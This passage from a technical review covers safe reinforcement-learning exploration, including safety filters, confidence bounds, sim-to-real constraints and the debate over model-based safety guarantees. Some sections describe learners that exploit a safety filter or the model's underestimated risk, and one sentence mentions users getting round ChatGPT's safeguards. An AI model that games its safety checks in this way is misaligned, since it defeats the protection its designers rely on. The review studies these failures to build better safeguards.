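ε_i = ε · (1 − √ρ^i) / (1 − √ρ)

Here ε reflects the size of the model error, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is higher when feedback corrects deviations more slowly. The paper uses ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, which tighten the limits by 2 per cent one step ahead, 20 per cent ten steps ahead and 38 per cent twenty steps ahead. The plan must also stay where the model's uncertainty is below a threshold, so better data allow it to enter new regions. Under the paper's theorem, the filter keeps the system safe with the chosen probability for any tightening, provided the model error is small enough for that tightening. In the experiment, the tightening was set by sampling simulations, which is weaker evidence of safety than the theorem.

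In a simulated test of the filter, a pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The initial data came only from around the bottom position. After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the top without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner exceeded the limit.

The planning has to finish within one control step. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), a later version of the paper, presents this as the trade-off for avoiding offline work that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) instead run the predictive calculation offline, using a mathematical model to find all combinations of state and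 action from which the system can still meet its constraints. During training, the filter only has to move each proposed action to the nearest point in this set, which suits machines with very fast control loops. They report successful exploration and stable convergence on a nonlinear laboratory rig with one degree of freedom. A single joint is the easiest case because the set grows quickly with each added joint. With 100 values each for position, speed and action, one joint gives a million entries, and six would give 10³⁶. The set also has to be recomputed whenever the model changes.

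A predictive filter can work without handwritten constraints. *Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that plans a way back to states the machine has already visited safely, much as Moldovan and Abbeel required that the machine be able to return.

### ATACOM and directional constraints

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes what the learner's actions mean so that ordinary choices respect the constraints. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method and extend it. Each constraint has the form k(s) ≤ 0. ATACOM adds a *slack variable* w, the distance left before the constraint binds, so that k(s) + w = 0. All states and slacks that satisfy this equation form a surface, and the system stays safe if it moves only along the surface.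 The action sent to the machine is the part of this expression that concerns the actuators:

−J⁺ψ − λJ⁺(k + w) + B·a_L

The drift ψ is the rate at which k would change without any action, and J describes how actions and changes in slack affect the constraint. J⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse for matrices that are not square. From left to right, the terms cancel the drift, pull the system back if it has left the surface, and let the learner's action a_L move it along directions B that stay on the surface. The factor e^(qw) − 1 scales changes in slack and approaches zero near the constraint. The constant q sets how close to the constraint this effect begins.

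For the cart, w is x − v²/6. With the weakest brake in the model, a speed of 2 m/s and q at 10 per metre, the formula gives:

| Slack | Braking from the drift term | Learner's remaining influence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | almost none | almost 100% |
| 10 cm | 58% of full | 65% |
| 1 cm | 99.7% of full | 5% |

This method uses only matrix operations, with no optimisation at each step. However, it requires dynamics in which actions enter linearly, formulas for the constraints and their derivatives, and, in most practical cases, no more binding constraints than the machine has independent actions.

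The original method weakens motion away from a constraint boundary as well as motion toward it, so a learner near a boundary has trouble leaving. Magliano and colleagues calculate whether the proposed action would move the learner closer to each constraint, and switch off the constraints it would move away from. This leaves the safety guarantee unchanged if the model is perfect.

The new version of ATACOM was tested with 15 random seeds per experiment on three simulated tasks: air hockey with an industrial robot arm, air hockey with a simpler arm that moves in a plane, and a drone that follows a target around a pillar. It learned faster than the original in all three, and its constraint violations were generally lower or similar, except at the start of training. A standard learner without constraints could not learn the industrial arm's task. All versions of ATACOM had close to zero violations,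 but not exactly zero. The industrial arm's faster strokes may cause small violations because the model leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller. An earlier version of ATACOM has fine-tuned policies on a real air-hockey robot, but learning from scratch on such hardware is left to future work.

### When the model changes during learning

As data narrow the range for b, the filter can act later. In the earlier example, 99 stops averaging 4 m/s² raised the lower end of the range from 3 to 3.72 and moved the braking point from 0.67 m to 0.54 m. If b is actually 3.4, the cart needs 0.59 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Before the update, the filter would have stopped it with 8 cm to spare.

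An update that makes the filter more cautious can also cause trouble during a run. Suppose the lower end is 3.47 and the cart is 0.60 m from the wall at 2 m/s, just inside the safe set. If a new estimate reduces the lower end to 3.2, the cart needs 0.63 m to stop, and no action from its current state is certified. Switching models only between episodes avoids this, provided the next start is safe under the new model.

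Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, use bounds that can only tighten. They study a machine with known dynamics in a place with unknown hazards, like a cart with a known brake and a wall somewhere in the dark. A location s is safe if an unknown function g(s) is at least zero, and a Gaussian process learns g from noisy measurements. After n measurements the lower bound is:

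l_n(s) = max{ l_(n−1)(s), μ_(n−1)(s) − √β_n · σ_(n−1)(s) }

Similarly, the upper bound u_n takes the smaller value. A location that counts as safe therefore still counts as safe after every later update, and an escape route certified earlier remains certified. This does no harm if every interval contains the true value, but a lower bound that is too high stays in place no matter how strongly later data contradict it.

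The machine travels only to places that it can reach safely and from which it can return to a known safe set. Among these it measures wherever the gap between the bounds is at least a chosen accuracy ε. With γ_n as the maximum information gain, exploration ends after at most n measurements, where n is the largest number that satisfies:

n / (β_n · γ_n) ≤ 8 / ( ε² · ln(1 + 1/σ²) )

The multiplier uses √β_n = B + 4σ·√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/p)), where p is the accepted chance that the bounds are wrong. With a norm bound B of 1, noise σ of 0.1, p of 5 per cent, an accuracy ε of 0.1 and an information gain γ_n of 10, the limit is about 10,800 measurements. Halving ε at least quadruples the limit. The practical algorithm, SAGEMPC, explores only as far as the goal requires and replans after each measurement. The demonstration used a simulated car model among unknown obstacles. The method assumes the dynamics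 are known from the start, so it does not address a weak brake.

### Checking the model in flight

Fisac and colleagues let the bounds change in both directions and add a test of whether the current ones still deserve trust. Recomputing V takes seconds or longer, but a Gaussian process can absorb a new measurement almost at once. Between recomputations, the filter tracks the probability that the old bound on the disturbance still holds at the current state:

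λ(s) = P( d(s) ∈ D(s), given all data so far )

The learner keeps control only while V(s) is above zero and λ(s) is above a chosen threshold. Suppose b was estimated at 4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, giving a 95 per cent range of 3.61 to 4.39. If new data move the estimate to 3.6 and the standard deviation stays the same, λ, the probability that b lies in the original range, drops from 95 to 48 per cent. The filter then applies the safe action, although V still appears positive.

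In theory, the safe policy can protect the machine even if the model isn't right everywhere. Every contour on which V has a constant value of zero or more encloses a set within which the policy can keep the machine, and the bounds need to be right along only one such contour between the machine and failure. Checking whole contours is slow, however, because the available numerical methods handle only about 25 points at a time. The flight tests used the local probability λ(s), which by itself provides no guarantee for the whole flight.

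The tests used real four-rotor drones that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m while a learner improved the vertical controller. In one flight the learner started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so its first action was to let the drone fall. The filter applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learner could make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds the drone was roughly following its target path without having crashed.

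Another flight tested bounds that changed as data came in. The drone began with a cautious limit of ±1.5 m/s² on unexplained acceleration. After ten seconds of data, a new model produced a safe set that was too large. As measurements approached the edge of the new bounds, λ fell, and the filter repeatedly steered the drone away from the ground. A third model, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a set between the other two in size, and the filter stopped intervening for low confidence.

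In the last test, the team switched on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into the flight. The model did not include the fan's airflow. With the check, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed region. Without the check, it struck the ground repeatedly, although the bound of ±2 m/s² had amply covered the model's errors before the fan came on.

The check works only if the evidence arrives in time. A drone measures unexplained forces continuously, but a coasting cart produces no data about its brake until it brakes. If it first brakes at the last safe moment, detecting a weak brake does not prevent it from crashing into the wall. The cart's designers could require it to tap the brake briefly when it is farther from the wall.

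### When no safe action remains

A sudden gust, a sensor error or a new model can leave the machine in a state for which the filter's planning problem has no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail in this way. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which the plan may violate for a penalty. This second problem always has a solution, and under their assumptions it steers the system back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrate this in numerical examples.

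*FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network as the filter for machines with many actuators, where solving an optimisation problem at every step can be too slow. Training penalises both changes to the learner's action and violations of a learned safety condition, with increasing weight on violations as training proceeds. When no action satisfies the condition, the filter still returns one that balances the two penalties, with most of the weight on safety. For a cart that is slightly too close to the wall, that would be nearly full braking. The cart could still stop in time, because the safe set is calculated for the weakest brake and the real one may be stronger. If the cart has truly left the viability kernel, braking can only make the collision less severe.

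### Whether a filter holds back learning

Fisac and colleagues observed that a filter can slow learning. While the filter kept the falling drone off the floor, the learner received little information about what its own commands would have done. The drone also *chattered*, as the learner repeatedly pushed it towards the boundary and the filter pushed it back. A related problem arises when the filter maps many proposals to the same action. At the edge of the safe set, coasting, light braking and half braking all become full braking and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which proposal was better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares making the correction part of the environment with making it a layer inside the policy, through which the learner calculates how its proposals affect the final action.

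Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not reduce final performance. The machine and a fixed filter together form one ordinary decision problem for the learner. The filter leaves safe policies unchanged and makes every other policy safe, so the best achievable performance is that of the best safe policy. An algorithm that converges to the optimum on ordinary decision problems will therefore reach that performance with the filter in place. In simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, they saw no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter.

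The proof shows that filters do not necessarily reduce performance, but its conditions are hard to meet during safe exploration. A perfect filter requires the exact safe set, which for the cart means knowing b. If the filter uses b = 3 when the true value is 4, it prevents the cart from keeping its full speed until 0.50 m from the wall, so the cart arrives about 0.08 seconds later than it safely could. This loss is small, but it could be larger on a machine with more unknowns. The proof also assumes a fixed filter, whereas the filter changes each time the model is refined, and it does not establish how long learning takes.

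### Policies that rely on the filter

A learner trained behind a filter may never learn to be safe without it. If the cart earns reward only for stopping close to the wall, the policy "never brake" does well because the filter brakes just in time. Without the filter, the same policy hits the wall at 2 m/s. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues regard this dependence as acceptable if the filter stays in place after training. Even then, the policy takes the cart to the edge of the safe set in every run, where an error in the filter can cause a collision. If b is 2.8 and the filter assumes at least 3, the cart hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s each time. A policy that itself braked fully from 1 m away would stop the cart 29 cm short of the wall.

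Their main remedy is to subtract a penalty for corrections from the reward, where u_L is the learner's action and u the action after filtering:

reward − weight · ‖u_L − u‖²

A penalty for corrected actions reaches the learner before anything breaks, unlike a penalty for a crash. It grows with the size of the correction, so a slightly unsafe proposal receives a smaller penalty than a very unsafe one. As with other penalties, the result depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted, and the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

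Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the penalty, filtered actions during training, and started episodes only in states where the filter could find an escape route. They tested these changes in simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone. A controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once they added it, because the controller had never encountered the corrections. Training with the filter and the penalty made the flight smoother and more accurate. Across their experiments, the changes also reduced the data needed and eliminated constraint violations during training.

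## Why the risk in the model can differ from the risk in the world

Model checks, confidence sets and safety filters all let a learner act when the calculated risk is low.

1. The policy's risk, as calculated in the model, is below the tolerance.
2. The model is *well calibrated*, which means that its confidence set contains the true dynamics with the stated probability.
3. The constraint covers the harm that the team wants to prevent.
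4. The policy's real risk is therefore low.

Each of the first three statements can be false without any sign of it in the calculation. Polymenakos and colleagues state this explicitly for SafePen, which accepts only policies that are safe according to the current GP model. The search for a good policy can also favor policies whose risk the model underestimates, and the machine can change after the team has collected its data.

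### How a normal distribution can hide a crash

SafePen's moment matching treats the predicted state at each step as normally distributed. The risk of failure depends on the tail of the distribution, and two distributions with the same mean and covariance can have very different tails.

Suppose the floor under the cart is dry in nine runs out of ten and wet in the other. The brake slows the cart at 4 m/s² on a dry floor and 2.5 m/s² on a wet one, so a cart moving at 2 m/s needs 0.50 m or 0.80 m to stop. The stopping distance has a mean of 0.53 m and a standard deviation of 0.09 m. If the cart brakes from 0.75 m, it crashes in every wet run, a risk of 10 per cent. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a risk of 0.7 per cent, so the policy would pass a check with a tolerance of 1 per cent. If the cart brakes from 0.55 m, the true risk is still 10 per cent, but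 the normal distribution gives 41 per cent.

In *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) constructed a system in which the error from moment matching builds up from step to step. At each step, a state between −1 and 1 is raised to its fourth power but keeps its sign, so it shrinks towards zero. A state outside that range stays where it is. When the starting state is normally distributed around zero with a variance of 0.6, about 20 per cent of starts lie outside the range. Moment matching predicts a variance of 0.45 after one step, then 0.29, 0.13 and 0.02. After five steps it predicts a state almost exactly at zero, but the true variance never falls below 0.38.

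*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, a 2015 paper on PILCO, reports a similar problem with a double pendulum. Early in learning, the pendulum's possible paths split into separate groups, which a single normal distribution described poorly. The paper also reports that the approximation improved as training went on, because PILCO tends to select controllers that draw the paths together. This timing is bad for safe exploration because the predictions are least reliable when the learner has the least data.

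SafePen also multiplies the safe shares of all the steps as if the steps were independent, which usually underestimates the chance that a whole run is safe. In the earlier example, this gave 89 per cent for five steps, but the true figure is 97.7 per cent if the same runs are dangerous at every step. The underestimate may offset an error in the tails, but it is not guaranteed to.

Polymenakos, Laurenti and their co-authors replace the normal distribution with a tube around the predicted path. Let e_t be the distance between the actual and the predicted state at step t, and K_t the width of the tube on each side. If J is the probability that at least one state inside the tube at step t leads to a state outside it at step t+1, then:

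P(e_(t+1) > K_(t+1)) ≤ J · P(e_t ≤ K_t) + P(e_t > K_t)

At each step, the computer chooses the smallest width that keeps this bound below a tolerance ε. The team tested the method on a simulated car too weak to climb a hill without first rolling back to gain speed. For a sequence of five actions and an ε of 10 per cent, the tube for the car's position widened from 0.02 to 0.225, and 91.6 per cent of 1,000 simulated paths stayed inside. Polymenakos and colleagues recommend replacing SafePen's check with the tube.

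The tube's extra width sometimes makes the method reject a safe policy. In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method also assumes that the GP describes the machine correctly. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) accounts for error in the model by enclosing each next state in an ellipsoid that contains it with high probability, but its bounds need constants that Polymenakos, Laurenti and their co-authors consider very difficult to compute in practice.

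### A guessed multiplier and a wrong norm bound

Even an exact calculation is of little use if the confidence set is too narrow. The set's width depends on the multiplier β, which is derived in the theorems from the norm bound B, the noise and the data. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined SafeOpt, which enlarges a set of safe settings one trial at a time. As far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt or its variants used a guessed β instead of the derived one, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They grant that these programs have worked well in practice, but the safety theorem does not apply to them.

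Their first experiment tested the confidence band alone. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. They then fitted a GP with the correct kernel and set β to 2. On average, the true function left the band somewhere in 27 per cent of the data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which suggests that the band was nearly always right for some functions and usually wrong for others.

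A band that is wrong somewhere causes harm only if the learner acts on the error. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. They set the proved β for a failure probability of at most 1 per cent. The last row of the table shows their own method, LoSBO, which does not use β for safety.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
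|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proved β, norm bound of 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proved β, correct norm bound of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Proved β, norm bound of 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The theorem's limit of 1 per cent unsafe runs applies to every function, not just to the average. With a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, the average rate was 0.86 per cent, but on the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. A team with a single machine has only one function and cannot know whether it is one that exceeds the limit.

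The correct bound removed the violations but left almost a third of the runs unable to explore. Doubling it as a precaution left more than two-thirds unable to explore. The team therefore needs a fairly accurate value, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to get one. Mathematicians have many descriptions of the norm, such as how much a function oscillates at high frequencies for some kernels, but none of them lets an engineer turn ordinary knowledge of a machine into a numerical bound.

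Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe presented the same experiments to control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025). They conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type methods as long as that safety depends on a numerical norm bound. They did not test SOOPER or SBSRL, but the GP theorems for both also depend on such a bound.

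The kernel can also be wrong. If its length scale does not suit the machine, the true function may have no finite norm under that kernel, so no value of B is large enough. Programs often adjust the length scale during learning, but the theorem applies to a fixed one.

### Safety from a maximum rate of change

LoSBO, short for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization", needs two numbers from its designers. One is a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that the outcome can change per unit of change in the setting. The other is E, the largest possible measurement error. After a trial at setting a with a measured outcome y, LoSBO certifies every setting a′ for which:

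y − E − L · |a − a′| ≥ h

Here h is the lowest safe outcome. The rule holds because the true outcome at a is at least y − E, and moving to a′ can lower it by at most L times the distance. With E = 5 cm and h = 0, the rule gives the cart's steps of 30 cm, 10 cm and 3 cm from the SafeOpt example.

LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which certified setting to try next. A poor β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so engineers can tune it freely. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores well and suspect that it fails in some unusual cases, although they saw no such failures in their tests.

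The table shows no safety violations for LoSBO, which confirms the proof but is weak evidence about real machines. The experimenters measured the Lipschitz constant L on the true function and added 10 per cent, and they knew the noise bound E exactly. A team working with a real machine can do neither, though Fiedler and colleagues suggest that L can be estimated from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Normally distributed noise has no upper bound, so E can then only be a value that errors rarely exceed.

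Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is usually unknown too and that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm. They also show how abruptly behaviour can change at the edge of safety, using a system whose distance from its resting point changes by a factor of a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its initial value if a = 0.9999, and grows to about 22,000 times that value if a = 1.0001. A valid L has to cover this jump, but a careful team has no data there.

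### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and his co-authors propose estimating the norm during learning instead. The first version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), generates random functions that agree with the measurements so far and takes their average norm plus a statistical margin as its estimate. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such functions.

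The 2025 version ranks 1,000 random functions by their norms. With its standard settings, it discards roughly the 80 largest and uses the next largest norm as B, unless a neural network's estimate is higher. The method assumes that the norms of the true function and the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. If that holds, and with 99 per cent confidence in the norm estimate, the probability that all trials are safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent.

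The estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial test functions, or 1 per cent, and the theorem allows 10 per cent. These functions were generated in a similar way to the random functions, so the assumption was close to true by design. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned two settings of a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm. In 30 iterations, they improved the controller considerably without an unsafe trial.

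They acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real machines come from, so their assumption is in effect a prior belief. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating a Lipschitz constant from data requires trials that must already be safe, and the same problem applies to estimating the norm. The function may look smooth in measurements from the safe region but change sharply just beyond it. Tokmak and colleagues respond in part by estimating separate norms for small regions around the measurements. Exploring safely does not require knowing how the function behaves far away, though it still requires knowing how it behaves at the points the learner will try next.

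### Calibrating on held-out trials

*Conformal prediction* sets the multiplier from the model's observed errors and needs no norm bound. A common version works as follows.

1. The team keeps n trials out of the data used to fit the model.
2. For each of them, it divides the size of the prediction error by the standard deviation that the model predicted.
3. It sorts these ratios and takes the k-th smallest as the multiplier, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

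With a probability of at least 1 − α, the error in the next trial is then at most the multiplier times the predicted standard deviation. With 99 held-out stops and an α of 5 per cent, k is 95. An α of 1 per cent requires at least 99 held-out stops, and with fewer, the method gives no finite multiplier.

The added assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning the new trial comes from the same source as the held-out ones, so every order of the trials is equally likely. A safe learner breaks this assumption whenever it explores. If the 99 stops were all at 1 m/s, they give no guarantee for the first stop at 2 m/s. The basic method also covers only one new trial. If α is 5 per cent, the general bound on the chance of at least one miss in 15 episodes is 75 per cent, whereas the proved β covers all inputs and episodes together.

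Multiplying the spread of an ensemble of neural networks by a constant has the same limit. It helps if the spread is too small by a similar factor everywhere. But where all the networks make the same mistake, the spread is close to zero and stays close to zero after rescaling.

### Why the safest-looking policy is often not so safe

A model can be right on average and still mislead a team that uses it to choose among many policies. Suppose there are 100 policies, each with a true risk of 10 per cent, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 7.5 percentage points, below zero. The policy that looks safest therefore has an estimated risk of about 2.5 per cent, a quarter of its true risk.

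A check based on the same estimates does not prevent this. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a single policy chosen in advance has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by mistake, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes by mistake is over 99 per cent.

Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated risk adds more bias when there are more candidates, and an optimiser may compare thousands. Similar policies usually have similar errors, which reduces the bias. If all the errors were identical, choosing the lowest estimate would add no bias, though every estimate could still be too low. SafePen is exposed to this bias because it uses the same safety estimate to guide its search and to decide whether the resulting policy may run. In the simulated junction task, the bias was not large enough to push the collision rate above the tolerance.

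The team can assess the chosen policy again with a second model, fitted to separate data. In the example, the new estimate would average 10 per cent and would usually reveal the problem. However, this leaves less data for each model, and data from a real machine are scarce. The team can instead add a margin to each estimate that is wide enough for all candidates at once. To be 95 per cent sure that no policy's risk exceeds its upper bound, the team has to add about 5 percentage points if there is one policy, but almost 10 to each estimate if there are 100.

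A valid confidence set for the dynamics provides a margin for model error that covers every policy simultaneously. Replacing the value of β from the proof with 2 therefore removes protection that is likely to be needed when an optimiser chooses the policy.

### From simulation to a race car and a walking robot

*Domain randomisation* is a common way to prepare a policy for a machine whose physical properties are uncertain. The learner trains in many simulators that differ in settings such as friction or motor strength, and the constraint limits the average cost across them. As with SafePen's estimate of safety, a policy can satisfy this constraint even if it would crash in every run on a machine whose brake is among the weakest in the range.

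*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even very accurate simulators can lead to an unsafe choice. In one version of its example, a learner chooses between two actions that can lead to a state with both a reward and a cost. The probability of reaching that state is 51 per cent for the first action and 50 per cent for the second in every simulator, but 52 and 51 per cent on the real system. The limit is 51 per cent. The learner picks the first action because it earns more and just meets the limit in simulation, but that action exceeds the limit on the real system. A much smaller error has the same effect, because the learner uses all of the permitted risk.

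They also prove a bound on the difference between simulated and real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + L · γ/(1 − γ) · G

G is the average distance between the next states that the simulators and the real machine produce, and L is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With γ at 0.99, a G of 0.001 can add about 0.1·L to the cost. The optimised policy, As and colleagues note, may spend much of its time in states where the simulators underestimate the cost, which is another instance of the selection effect.

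G is unknown before the policy runs on the machine, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the predictions of several simulators differ. At each step, n simulators predict the next state, and SPiDR adds λ times the variance of their predictions to the cost. This makes the learner avoid situations where small differences in physics lead to very different results, such as when a robot is about to stumble. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

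The team trained policies purely in simulation, then tested each one in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged robot. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but clearly violated it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. On the race car, SPiDR's policies were slower but earned more reward, because those trained with domain randomisation often overshot the target. On the four-legged robot, SPiDR completed all of its trials without falling, while a rival method designed for robustness completed only about 12 per cent. The trials were few, but they are enough to show that a constraint can hold in simulation and fail on hardware.

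SPiDR's guarantee assumes that the cost changes at a limited rate from state to state and that the real dynamics are close to the mixture of simulators. The proved bound includes a term for the distance between the real dynamics and this mixture, and adding more simulators does not reduce it. If every simulator models a dry floor, they all predict the same braking for the cart, so the added cost is small however wet the real floor is.

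### When the machine changes

A confidence set describes the machine that produced the data. If someone mops the floor and braking falls to 2.5 m/s², a filter designed for at least 3 m/s² brakes too late, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. The probability δ in a safety theorem covers the chance of misleading data from an unchanged machine, not the chance of a wet floor. If the team thinks the floor is wet one day in fifty, it has to add that 2 per cent to δ itself.

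Wear is harder to notice because it happens gradually. In the earlier example, 99 stops that averaged 4 m/s² gave a plausible range of 3.72 to 4.28. Suppose the brake then loses 0.002 m/s² with each of the next 300 stops, all of which start at a safe distance from the wall. Its true strength is now 3.4, but the GP weights old and new stops equally and puts the mean at about 3.77. The same formula for β gives a range of 3.63 to 3.92, which is narrower because there are more data but no longer contains the true value. If the cart brakes 0.55 m from the wall, the latest point that would be safe at 3.63, it hits the wall at 0.5 m/s.

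Engineers can discard old data or use a kernel that treats measurements far apart in time as less closely related. Either method requires an assumption about how quickly the machine can change. Old measurements then have little effect, so the range eventually stops narrowing and the cart has to keep a larger margin.

Delays and sensor faults have similar effects. If the brake command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the brake, the cart travels another 20 cm at full speed. A cart that should start braking 0.67 m from the wall then starts at 0.47 m and hits the wall even if it brakes at the expected 4 m/s². If the speed sensor shows 2.0 m/s when the cart is moving at 2.2 m/s, the cart needs 0.81 m to stop with the weakest plausible brake. A faulty sensor also corrupts the measurements from which the learner estimates b, and can cause errors in both the filter and any program that checks it.

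### Harm that the constraint leaves out

A perfectly accurate model can still give a misleading estimate of risk if the constraint leaves out some kinds of harm. The cart's constraint forbids only contact with the wall. If a person stands 20 cm in front of the wall, a policy that always stops the cart 10 cm from the wall satisfies the constraint but hits the person every time. Hard braking may also throw the load off the cart or overheat the brake, and a risk calculated only from contact with the wall includes neither.

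The learner can make such omissions more serious. It earns more reward the closer it stops, so it tends to brake late and hard, which increases the strain on the load. A designer who wrote the constraint with gentle braking in mind might never have seen a load fall. In the swimmer task, the standard simulated robot had no safety limits, so a policy that forced a joint to its extreme would have counted as safe until Polymenakos and his co-authors added joint limits.

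Adding constraints helps with harms that the designers can name and measure. It also shrinks the safe set, and the designers need a model and a sensor for each new quantity they constrain.

### The dispute over guarantees from a world model

The safety theorems for SOOPER, SBSRL and the filters all hold relative to a model. Researchers disagree about how much such guarantees are worth for AI systems more generally. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI should come with them. Their approach combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which either proves that the system meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it does. For the cart, these could be the braking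 equation with b between 3 and 5, a ban on contact with the wall, and a program that checks each stopping distance.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. Testers may miss a serious fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day after its release. A driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions, but the estimate may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

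The main objection is that a proof applies to the model, which may not match the world. A proof for every b between 3 and 5 does not protect a cart on a wet floor, where b may fall outside that range. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in their definition. The world model should include every effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen. It can also be a set of models or a probability distribution over them, like the confidence sets in safe exploration.

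Overestimation makes the cart more cautious, however. Extending its range down to 1 m/s² to allow for ice, for example, means braking from 2 m away, and extending it further would eventually make the cart too cautious to be useful. The designers can also extend the range only for conditions they have thought of, and the examples of delay and sensor faults show how easily they can leave something out of the model.

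A defender of the approach can cite Dalrymple and colleagues, who argue that every empirical evaluation also relies on fairly strong assumptions, in particular that the test conditions resemble those of later use. An explicit model at least lets other people inspect its assumptions, and a program can sometimes check whether they still hold. In the drone flights with the fan, the filter detected that its model no longer fitted and kept the drone away from the disturbance.

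The comparison with bridges supports the value of theory, but an AI system needs a model that is accurate over a much wider range of conditions. An optimiser tends to find policies that do well because of errors in the model, whereas the loads on a bridge do not depend on what its designers left out of the calculation. The model for an AI system must therefore be accurate over everything the optimiser might try, not just under expected conditions.

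The safety specification is also difficult to write, because harm to people is harder to define than contact with a wall. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general. They suggest defining them for particular settings, or using several specifications at once, so that the guarantee does not depend on a single definition. Using several specifications lowers the chance of missing a harm, although specifications by the same designers may all omit the same one.

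Shared causes can also make backup components fail together. If two components each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues use this calculation to show how engineers can obtain strong bounds. But two brakes on the same floor are not independent, because a wet floor can make both fail, and the chance of that could be close to the chance that the floor is wet.

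Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety case to combine theory with experiments, and they expect tests in randomised simulators to give stronger bounds than ordinary tests. The SPiDR experiments are a reason for caution here, because policies that met their constraint in randomised simulators broke it on both real machines. When a cart's braking is the only unknown, a team can at least measure it on wet and dry floors and decide which range to assume. An AI system that works among people has far more unknowns, and nobody has a complete list of them.

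## What trials on real machines can confirm

A team that does not want to rely on a model can run the policy on the machine and count the failures. If there are none, the best estimate of the failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be well above that. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

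p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. With fewer trials, the exact formula gives a noticeably lower limit.

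| Trials without failure | 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

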